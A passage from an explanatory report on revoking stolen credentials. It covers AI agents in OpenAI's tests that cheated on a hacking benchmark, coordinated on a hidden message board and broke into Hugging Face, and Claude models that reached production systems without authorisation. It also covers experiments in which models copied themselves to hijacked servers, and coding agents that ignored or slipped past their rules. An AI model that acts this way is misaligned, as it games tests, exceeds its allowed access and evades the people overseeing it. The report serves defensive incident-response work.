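5. Look for anything the thief did with them.

Disconnecting the machine is safe because only a refusal from GitHub triggers the trap, and a disconnected machine gets no answer. The same should be true of the May version, which also waited for a refusal. Both versions added files to the settings of coding tools, and uninstalling the infected package left those files in place. Marinho therefore advises rebuilding the machines that build software, and any other machine on which the malware definitely ran. Strobes Security recommends changing credentials from a clean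 machine.

Disconnecting a laptop stops the malware on it, but the thief still has copies of the credentials and can use them from anywhere. The defender should disconnect the machines within minutes and revoke the credentials as soon as the trap is gone. Waiting a day for the August version's background program to delete itself would give the thief another day to use them.

Leaving the token alone isn't safe either, because GitHub will refuse it if it expires. GitHub also lets anyone who finds one of its tokens have it revoked, so a well-meaning stranger could set off the trap before the owner disconnects the machine.

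A company that can't find every infected machine may still have to revoke a stolen token. Suppose restoring a laptop from backup would cost $5,000, and the thief could do $50,000 of damage an hour with the token. Six minutes of delay would then cost as much as restoring the laptop. If the search is likely to take longer than that, the company should revoke the token and accept the loss of the files, a choice that good backups make much easier.

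In both versions, the background program tested only the GitHub token, so revoking a stolen cloud key first, from another computer, probably wouldn't trigger it. Marinho still advises cleaning the machine before touching any credential, which is safer for a defender who isn't sure which version they have.

### Checking that the intruder is out

The simplest test is for the owner to allow time for the change to spread, then try each old credential from a safe machine and confirm that the service refuses it. This would catch a key that someone replaced but forgot to revoke, but not a credential missing from the list.

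CISA tells agencies to watch for failed logins after changing the credentials used to manage network equipment. A failed login from an address the intruder has used shows that the revocation works and suggests that the intruder has no better way in. But many failed logins come from forgotten programs or employees' phones that still have the old password, so staff have to trace each one.

To find access the intruder created, the defender should next identify the owner of every account, key, connected app and login device, starting with those added since the break-in began. CISA has agencies remove any login device nobody can account for. It also has them check existing apps for new permissions, since an intruder can expand the access of an account that everyone recognises.

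Decoys can reveal an intruder whose activity otherwise looks normal, and NIST suggests considering such deception technologies as a way to identify threats. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) reports that in April 2025 someone triggered one of the thousands of decoy credentials the company had placed in its code and systems, and that the alert led staff to an intrusion. But a decoy works only if the intruder tries it. Grafana's published timeline of the 2026 theft doesn't mention a decoy alert, even though the intruder copied all of its code.

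A second rotation can fix mistakes in the first. Once the defender has removed the intruder and closed the way in, replacing every credential again makes useless any new ones the intruder copied during the first rotation. Grafana's second attempt was much broader than its first. Within four hours of confirming the theft, it suspended every app connected to its GitHub account, even those it had no evidence against. About 30 hours after confirming the theft, it finished replacing or suspending all the credentials the intruder might have reached. The company then reviewed 1,200 code repositories for tampering.

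Trivy's team eventually did the same, announcing a full reset that invalidated every credential issued before it (itaysk, 2026, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*). A full reset makes an incomplete list of exposed credentials matter less, but the defender still has to find any software the intruder left behind.

Outside investigators may catch what staff have overlooked. Grafana hired the security company Mandiant, which searched Grafana's records and found no evidence that anyone had altered the code delivered to users. But if the logs have gaps, as Okta's did, outside investigators can't see the missing activity either.

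A lack of visible activity is weak evidence that the intruder has gone. Trivy's attackers waited 18 days after the first rotation before their main attack, and Cloudflare's intruder waited almost four weeks to try the credentials the company had missed. CISA describes the SolarWinds intruders as extremely patient and warns that someone using stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user.

Suppose a defender believes there is a 20% chance that the intruder still has a working credential, and that the defender would notice half of such intruders within a month. If the month passes quietly, the chance falls to

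(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

If the defender would notice a quarter of them, it falls only to about 16%. Better monitoring makes a quiet month more informative, but neither result would justify switching the monitoring off.

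## Cases in which AI agents used stolen credentials

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems using software flaws and stolen credentials. Hugging Face shut them out a week before anyone knew whose agents they were. OpenAI also revoked credentials, first on 5 July, three days before the agents reached the internet, and again after discovering on 19 July that agents had attacked its own systems. Both companies have published unusually detailed accounts, so readers can check much of what each measure did.

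An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it, for example by running commands, without a person approving each step.

### How the agents came to share credentials

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks often looked for a way to cheat, and Artifactory was one of the few things they could reach.

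The agents found that they could leave notes for one another on Artifactory, and they came to use it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The three researchers, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they warn that the AI made mistakes.

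Because of the board, a credential that one agent found could soon be in the hands of hundreds of others.

### OpenAI's first revocation

Many of the tests shared one credential for Artifactory. On 26 June agents combined it with a flaw in the server to obtain an administrator's token, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. A monitoring tool reported unusual traffic the next day. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

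The agents' activity crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Investigators looked into the crash on 5 July and found signs that someone had taken over the server. OpenAI took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. It then started a new server, stopped giving new tests the shared credential and blocked the flawed route. The new server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and tests of this kind resumed the next day.

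At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server started, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Revoking the old credentials couldn't prevent this because the new route didn't need them. The agents soon also had a new message board, which Willison notes they could write to without logging in.

The response on 5 July closed the old route. Agents tried to obtain administrator rights again on 9 July and failed. They succeeded only on 13 July, through another flaw. But revocation contributed little to closing the old route, because if OpenAI had revoked the administrator's token and left the earlier flaw open, any agent with the shared credential could have obtained another token within minutes.

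Some of the agents that found the new route had been in training while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI thinks this probably made them more likely to try the same thing again. Replacing credentials or servers does not remove behavior that a model has learned.

### From exposed tokens to production credentials

The table combines OpenAI's timings with those Hugging Face published on 27 July, as reported in Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials.

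| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 18:14 | Agents find a leaked login for another company's storage service in a public archive |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents get a Hugging Face server to disclose production credentials |
| 11 July, 05:04 | An agent posts the production credentials on the message board |
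| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 20:23 to 21:32 | Agents read Hugging Face's secrets, including a store of 136 keys |
| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator rights on several groups of servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |

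The 14 user tokens were in a dataset on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face had issued them, so it was well placed to find and disable them, as GitHub does with many companies' keys. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials at this point, but may have counted differently. Agents in an unrelated test had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, so finding the 14 wasn't a rare piece of luck.

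A user token lets its holder do only what that user can do, such as upload a dataset. To gain more access, the agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. These flaws exposed production credentials, which Hugging Face's programs use to reach its databases and cloud accounts. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later, early on a Saturday morning.

By the end, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Delinea, the only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to hacking exercises.

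### Shutting out the agents before identifying them

Hugging Face's monitoring system linked the warning signs correctly but did not rate the alert as urgent or call the staff on duty. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, about 58 hours after they obtained the first production credentials. It also had to contact Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had taken over a Modal customer's application and were using it as a base.

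In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had revoked and rotated the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. By then the company knew that the intruder was an AI system, but not which model the system used or who ran it. The company considered that the model might be a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available one.

OpenAI didn't know who the intruder was either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

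Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own ExploitGym tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with the other company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them. Those two credentials led the companies to compare findings. Hugging Face had also come across two other matching clues in its own investigation, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

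Hugging Face had contained the intrusion seven days before this conversation. If it had waited to learn who was responsible, the stolen credentials would have stayed valid for another week. Copies were probably still on the message board, where other agents could find them.

The match was possible only because Hugging Face could recognise credentials it had retired. A company that revokes thousands of credentials in a hurry should keep a record of them, preferably as fingerprints that can't be used to log in. Similarly, in 2023 Microsoft used the key Storm-0558 had stolen to trace what the group had read.

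OpenAI doesn't report how many credentials it sent to Hugging Face on 20 July. If it sent more than two, Hugging Face may have missed some.

### A store of 136 keys

Staff who revoke 136 keys one by one can easily miss one, as the earlier calculation showed. Delinea reports that Hugging Face rotated every token and credential its infrastructure used, even on groups of servers that the agents had never entered, so it did not have to choose which ones to replace.

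That was wise, because revoking only the credentials found in Hugging Face's first search would have missed about three-quarters of the stolen secrets it later identified. The first search was an automated scan of the captured traffic. The agents had encoded much of the data they took, and Hugging Face found the remaining secrets only after working out the encoding.

Hugging Face used AI to compile the list because the agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to a freely available model and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also meant that the investigation didn't expose the stolen credentials to anyone else.

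Delinea argues that the mistake was to put 136 keys behind a single permission, so that one successful read was enough to steal them all. It sells products meant to prevent this, but its argument is still sound. Keeping keys together does help in one way after a theft, because staff already have a list of what to revoke.

The agents did most of the later damage with only a few of the stolen credentials. One belonged to an internal service that connected to many groups of servers. Hugging Face had given the service the same credential for every group, with full administrator rights, and the agents used it to take control of two groups within a second. Hugging Face has since shut the service down and is rebuilding it.

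OpenAI lost even more secrets than Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. If staff revoking that many secrets missed only one in a thousand on average, they would still have about a 62% chance of missing at least one.

### One network key and 181 machines

Another of the 136 keys was for Tailscale, software that joins a company's computers into a private network. Hugging Face's automated test machines used this key to join the network, and any number of machines could use it. Tailscale (2026) says that the agents copied the key to computers outside Hugging Face and enrolled 181 machines. Each received the same access as a genuine test machine.

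Revoking such a key prevents more machines from joining. But each machine gets its own key when it joins, so the defender also has to find and remove the machines that have already joined. Revoking only the stolen key could leave an intruder with 181 ways to get back in.

Noze says the agents reached 181 devices. Tailscale's version is more likely to be right, because Tailscale makes the software and Delinea agrees with its version. The total may count some machines more than once, because the agents' machines didn't save their network identities and would probably have joined as new ones after a restart.

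A single-use key would have let in at most one machine. Tailscale recommends using no stored key at all. Instead, a test machine can get short-lived proof of its identity from its cloud provider, and the network checks that proof. The agents' computers couldn't have obtained this proof because they were outside Hugging Face's cloud account. Tailscale already offered this method and accepts some blame for not making it easier to find.

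The agents also switched off the reports that their machines would have sent to Tailscale. A company that has turned on network logs still gets a record of the connections from the machine at the other end, which would help a defender find the machines to remove.

### New credentials from stolen signing keys

The agents stole one signing key from Hugging Face and another from OpenAI's Artifactory server, so revoking individual tokens couldn't stop them.

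The agents used Hugging Face's key to forge tokens that its systems accepted as genuine. Delinea, which relies on Hugging Face's July timeline, says investigators saw these tokens used only to read the agents' own datasets. But OpenAI later reported that an agent had used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI had the agents' records, so it could probably see actions that Hugging Face hadn't connected to the key. Hugging Face replaced the key along with its other credentials.

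The agents stole Artifactory's signing key on the morning of 13 July and used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI didn't notice for six days. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found the key material in a part of the server that anyone could read, where the earlier agents had left it together with code for forging tokens. The agents in the second test made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

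The agents that regained access had taken no part in the original theft and only had to find what others had left behind. They did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server because they could make a new token at any time.

Replacing the key before 19 July would have made the leftover files useless. Deleting the files would have been less effective, because the agents had also copied the key to an outside site. Hugging Face had replaced its stolen credentials by that date, and there is no report of agents getting back into its systems with leftover material. This comparison is only weak evidence for replacing keys quickly, because OpenAI couldn't replace a key it didn't know anyone had stolen, and it's unclear whether later agents ever tried Hugging Face's old credentials.

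OpenAI's response on 19 July also took several hours:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the account |

The agents read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the first alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, then rebuilt the affected systems.

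### What revocation achieved and what other measures achieved

The best evidence that revocation worked at Hugging Face comes from the agents' own records. On 13 July one agent told the others on the message board that a Hugging Face token was now definitely invalid and that this line of attack would no longer work. Another found that a token for a code-hosting service had stopped working, considered making a new one, and decided to wait. A third received an error that it blamed on an overloaded server. Only the first case clearly involved a Hugging Face credential that the company had stopped accepting. The other two failures could have had different causes, since Hugging Face cut network access the same day.

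Closing the flaws kept the agents from stealing the replacement credentials the same way they stole the first ones. At OpenAI, closing one flaw wasn't enough, because the agents kept finding others. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws.

Rebuilding the servers removed the programs that the agents had planted. The programs fetched new instructions from a public page every few seconds, so they could have kept running after Hugging Face revoked every key. If Hugging Face had only rebuilt the servers, the agents would still have had working copies of the keys.

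Hugging Face's existing limits on what each credential could do had also restricted the damage all weekend, before anyone responded. By Delinea's count, the limits blocked 84 operations against the company's credential store and encryption keys. The agents never managed to connect to the main production database.

It is hard to judge how much revocation helped end the attack, because a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, a day and a half before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Those that stopped included all 11 that Wijk and colleagues list as the most important coordinators. The researchers suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was.

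The attack continued on 12 and 13 July, which account for about 5,000 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, according to Noze's figures. Agents downloaded private source code in the early hours of the 13th. Hugging Face therefore stopped an active intruder, but a much weaker one than the 700 agents of the previous Saturday. Nobody knows whether the full group would have found another way in once its keys stopped working.

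Wijk and colleagues' investigation also covered only the period up to 13 July, so it includes little of what agents did after losing access. OpenAI chose that date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. The researchers saw that later agents had rediscovered the message board, but didn't study what those agents were doing.

### Claude models in three organisations' systems

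The break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. It found that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Delinea, which mentions the disclosure in an editor's note, says the methods were as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

An agent that guessed a weak password, rather than stealing it, can guess again after the owner changes it, so revocation helps only if the replacement is much harder to guess. Limiting the number of attempts would also help.

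Delinea's note doesn't cover how quickly the models got in or what ended their access. Anthropic appears to have found the incidents by looking back through its tests. If the organisations hadn't noticed anything, they would have had no reason to revoke the passwords until Anthropic told them.

### An AI-led theft in under an hour

Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises a real attack that the security company Sysdig recorded two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, in which an AI agent seems to have carried out most of the steps. On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a Marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running code, that its owner had left open to the internet. The agent took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them to fetch an SSH key, which programs and administrators use to log in to servers. It then copied a database. The attack took less than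 an hour.

Revoking the two cloud credentials would have been enough to stop the agent only before it fetched the SSH key. After that, the defender would have had to replace the SSH key too. Zero Hunt's summary doesn't say what ended the agent's access, but a defender who took an hour to notice would have been too late to save the database. Amazon's automatic quarantine wouldn't have helped, because these credentials never appeared in public code.

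The agent spread its requests over 11 internet addresses, so blocking any one of them would have achieved little. A rule that accepted the cloud credentials only from the owner's own addresses, like the one that protected Okta in 2025, would probably have blocked all 11 without anyone revoking the credentials.

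## Whether revocation could cut off an AI system acting through stolen access

Revoking credentials shut OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but it didn't stop the agents themselves. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. An AI system without a cooperative operator would be harder to stop. How much revocation could do against it depends on what it needs to keep running and which of those things credentials control.

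### What an AI system needs

An AI system needs a model and a computer powerful enough to run it. A model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. To affect anything outside its own machine, the system also needs a network connection and usually accounts on other people's services. It needs money if it has to pay for any of this.

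| Need | Credential that can control it | Where revocation doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An API key for a model that its developer hosts | The system has its own copy of the weights |
| Computing power | A login or key for a cloud account | The system runs on hardware that it rents or an ally owns |
| Network access | A key that admits machines to a private network | The system needs only the public internet |
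| Accounts | A password, session or token | The system opened the account itself and nobody suspects it |
| Money | A bank login or card number | The system holds cryptocurrency, which usually has no issuer who can cancel the key |

Stolen credentials can meet several of these needs at once. OpenAI's agents found exposed logins for four accounts at four public services. According to GitGuardian, they used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI found that in an unrelated test in May, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face token to set up a small program on Hugging Face's site that could fetch web pages for it. Revoking those credentials would have taken away the relay, the storage and the page-fetcher, but would not have affected the model or the computers it ran on.

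### A hosted model called with a stolen API key

Developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models on their own servers, and customers' programs send requests with an API key. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen key to run an agent on one of these models. The developer can stop the agent without finding the criminal's computers, because the agent's next request fails once the developer revokes the key.

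Revocation is most powerful here because the credential controls access to the model itself, and only a few companies issue keys for the leading models. The agent can't get around revocation by copying itself, since it has no access to its own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude and GPT models could spread to other computers. Because they couldn't copy their own weights, they had to copy an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published.

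However, the program that sends the requests keeps running and can try another key. If it has 200 stolen keys, uses one at a time, and loses each an hour after first using it, the agent can run for more than eight days. The developer could stop it sooner by refusing its requests under any key, but would have to recognise them from the agent's behaviour. The program could also switch to another company's model or to one it runs itself.

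### A copy of the model on hijacked machines

Air and colleagues, from Palisade Research, tested the next situation directly. They told an agent to break into a server through a deliberately vulnerable web application, find a login there, and use it to install a working copy of a model along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Three of the open-weight models they tested managed to copy themselves, the best of them in 33% of runs. The hosted models improved quickly from one version to the next:

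| Hosted model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. Stealing the login was rarely the hardest step, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed it in 35 of 36 runs.

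Copies could also make further copies. In one test, the researchers gave a single instruction to a small open-weight model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India, each time through a different flaw. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

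The agent needed the stolen login only until the new copy was running. After that, the copy had its own weights and did not depend on the machine it came from. Changing the server's password at that point would have kept the agent from logging in again but left the copy running. To stop the copy, the owner would have had to switch off the server or remove the software. On a hijacked cloud account, the cloud company can go beyond revoking the key that started the machines and shut them all down.

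Revocation could still prevent a copy if it came early enough. Installing one took 30 to 60 minutes, much of it spent transferring up to 119 gigabytes of weights. An owner who changed the password and closed the agent's open connection within that time might interrupt the transfer.

The experiments don't show how often that would work, because nobody was defending the servers. Each server had one simple flaw, stored a login where the agent could find it, and had the powerful graphics chips the model needed. The researchers also gave the agent the server's address. They think finding suitable vulnerable servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread.

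Researchers worried about such copying before models could do all of it. As Air and colleagues recount, METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divided replication into obtaining resources, extracting the model's weights, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups when allowed ten attempts. RepliBench tested each skill separately, while the Palisade experiments combined the break-in and the copying.

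The UK institute reported that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Models may be more likely to try under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent has deployed. An agent that keeps losing credentials would be in a similar position.

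### Hardware that the system rents or an ally owns

Renting hardware is cheap. Air and colleagues put the price at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller models in their tests and $5 to $8 for the largest. Running one of the smaller models for 30 days would cost $720 to $1,440.

If the AI system rents computing power with money it earned, there is no stolen credential to revoke and no victim to report a theft. The rental company can close the account, but it first needs a reason to suspect that customer, so someone has to identify the intruder, which revocation normally makes unnecessary. If an ally runs the system on its own hardware, there is no rental account to close. The ally could be a criminal gang, a government or, because smaller models can run on consumer hardware, one person with a good graphics card.

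Revoking a stolen password leaves an AI system with one fewer mailbox or server it can enter, but revocation can't shut down the system itself. Without any stolen credentials, it could still read public websites and write to people. To reach a company's private files, it would have to find a security flaw or persuade someone to let it in.

A system could also hide until defenders relax. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) imagines one that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the emergency seems to be over, the program uses stored credentials to reach the devices and restart the model. Revoking those credentials before then would keep the pieces apart, but the defender would have to know the credentials existed. Gruetzemacher concedes that collecting so many would take long planning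 and considerable skill.

### An agent that misuses access it was given

An agent can cause trouble without stealing access. Companies give agents access to files, code and email so that they can work, and an agent may use that access in ways its owner never intended. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their first message board with the shared Artifactory credential, without exploiting any flaw.

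The owner knows which credential the agent has and can usually revoke it themselves. Misuse is hard to notice, though, because the credential is valid and the service allows what the agent is doing with it.

*Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, describes an imaginary agent, SalesGenie, that is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. An ordinary check lets it through because both the agent and the employee directing it have valid credentials. A second check compares the request with their normal work and finds that the employee handles only financial-services customers in the US Northeast. If the logs also show an attempt to send data out, the system can revoke some or all of the access. In serious cases, only the security team can restore it, perhaps after interviewing the employee and their manager.

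Owners can also be wrong about what their controls cover. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, describes a developer who wanted to prevent an agent from ever deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a code project, but the agent twice deleted one. In another case, an agent's safety rules loaded only when it opened files with one tool. It edited files another way, without the rules, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Withholding the relevant permission would have been safer than putting a rule in the agent's instructions, because a service can enforce a permission whatever the agent does.

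AI companies' own agents are an especially awkward case, because their work may require access to the computers that run the models. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether such agents could start unauthorised copies of themselves inside the company. It suggests they might do so because training rewards models for solving problems by any means available, including getting more computing power. Revoking the agents' access would stop further copies, but the company would also lose the work the agents were doing.

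### A simple model of growth

An intruder often uses one credential to find others. Whether revocation can keep up depends on how fast the intruder finds them and how long each one stays valid. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose each working credential yields *a* new ones per hour and lasts *T* hours before someone revokes it. Over its life it then yields a × T new credentials on average. The intruder's supply grows if

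a × T > 1

and dies out if a × T is below 1. With a = 0.5, each credential yields one new credential every two hours, so the break-even point is T = 2. The table starts with 100 stolen credentials. Each later row counts those the intruder found using the credentials in the row above.

| Round | Revoked after 1 hour (a × T = 0.5) | Revoked after 4 hours (a × T = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
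| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | About 13 | 800 |
| 4 | About 6 | 1,600 |

In the first case, the intruder gets about 200 credentials in total and then runs out. In the second, the number of working credentials soon starts doubling about every 1.7 hours.

Automatic revocation can be well within this limit, since AWS restricted a published decoy key in about a minute. Responses that wait for people are usually too slow. Hugging Face took about 58 hours to cut off the agents, and if each credential yielded one new one every two hours (a = 0.5), it would have led to 29 others in that time. If each credential yielded six new ones an hour, defenders would have to revoke it within ten minutes, but a deleted Google API key typically keeps working for about 16 minutes.

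The average also obscures the effect of credentials that defenders miss. Suppose they revoke 98% of stolen credentials after one hour, but the other 2% last 100 hours. The average life is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 hours. At a = 0.5, a × T is about 1.5, so the supply grows. Missing slightly more than 1% would be enough to make it grow. The missed credentials account for two-thirds of the average, so the defender should look for them. Revoking the other 98% twice as fast wouldn't help much.

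The model does not account for the limited number of real credentials, or for two stolen keys often leading to the same third one, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out the variation between credentials. Some yield nothing, while one at Hugging Face opened a store of 136 keys. An issuer can cancel thousands at once, but the model treats this as thousands of separate events. It leaves out access through software flaws, which needs no credential, and credentials the intruder saves for later. It also counts credentials, not running copies of the AI system, and a copy could keep running on rented hardware after the supply of stolen credentials fell to zero.

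### Reasons to expect revocation to work

GitGuardian argues that a stolen credential works the same way for a human or an AI, so the same defence works against both. It recommends credentials that last only as long as a single task, and points out that this doesn't require answering any open questions about AI. OpenAI's agents exploited new flaws, but much of their progress inside Hugging Face came from ordinary reusable keys.

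CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) supports this view with evidence from criminals' and spies' use of AI. By November 2026, the agency had responded to numerous US intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work. It found that the agents made attacks faster and more numerous but did not change attackers' techniques or the kinds of flaws they exploit. CISA therefore recommends familiar measures, such as giving each account as few permissions as possible.

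A defender can also revoke credentials without first working out what the AI system intended, which could take weeks. The official definitions depend on that intent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. (US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI systems.) An event doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, and a victim like Hugging Face has no way of knowing whether that happened.

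Defenders can also automate revocation. GitHub and several issuers already disable leaked keys within seconds. A company that hosts an AI model issues the keys, runs the model and keeps records of what the model did, so it could set up its detection system to revoke keys without asking anyone's permission.

### Reasons to doubt it

The intruder has the advantage in speed when people have to make the decisions. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes needed for each copy with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intrusion, a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant. They conclude that once an agent is spreading outside the system it started on, "there is no single off switch". Their evidence comes from easy targets, so the rate in practice would be lower, but ten days leaves time for many failed attempts. In the growth model, a credential that lasts ten days has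 to yield only slightly more than one new credential in that time for the supply to grow.

Automation helps only if something triggers it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its agents first gained administrator rights on its package server on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover this until 5 July. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

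Stolen credentials also come from many issuers, and nobody can order all of them to revoke. After the Drift breach, Salesforce could revoke its own tokens but not the Amazon keys that customers had pasted into support requests. CISA found that AI agents let attackers try a greater variety of routes, which suggests that future intrusions will involve more issuers. An intruder could keep some credentials in reserve, as the intruder at Cloudflare did for almost four weeks, and an AI system would lose almost nothing by waiting. Nobody can report a forged token or a lawfully rented computer as stolen.

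Reluctance to cause an outage may be the most common obstacle. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test in which agents had taken over its server. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA wants organisations to authorise containment in advance. Managers would still have to weigh misuse against an outage, but they could do so before an intrusion, which would remove the hours of argument from the exposure window.

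Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different situations in mind. The optimists are mostly describing theft from an organisation that controls its own credentials, where faster revocation clearly helps. Air and colleagues and Gruetzemacher are more concerned with copies that no longer need the access they started with, against which revocation does little. The July case is mainly of the first kind, because the agents never had their own weights or hardware.

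### Revocation in loss-of-control plans

Researchers have begun to write emergency plans for AI systems that escape human control. These plans give revocation surprisingly little attention.

In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Their main recommendations include "rapid and flexible" containment measures from developers and government help in protecting model weights, but nothing about credentials.

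Gruetzemacher's plan concentrates on physical infrastructure. It lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity as the five things an advanced AI system needs to operate worldwide. It groups responses into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the next extends to shutting down networks and groups of computers, and the most severe cuts off power despite the likely harm to billions of people. Revoking credentials would fit in the mildest class and should be included there explicitly, because cancelling every key in a company's account is far less destructive than disconnecting a data centre, and an organisation can do it without a government's approval.

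Gruetzemacher also proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents involving AI, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. They would act without waiting for a decision and be easy to reset. Automatic revocation would also act without waiting, but reactivating a stolen key would be dangerous because the thief's copy would work again. The reset has to use new credentials.

Other plans work at the level of governments. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now features in a California bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. RAND runs exercises in which participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such a committee could order a network shutdown, but an AI system that takes an hour to copy itself would have done so several times before the members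 finished discussing it, so decisions about individual credentials have to rest with the people who run the systems.

Official plans for AI incidents may come to include revocation by building on existing response procedures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), by two US officials, presents a government policy of adding AI incidents to those procedures instead of creating new ones. The existing procedures already cover stolen credentials, as CISA's instructions after the SolarWinds attack show.

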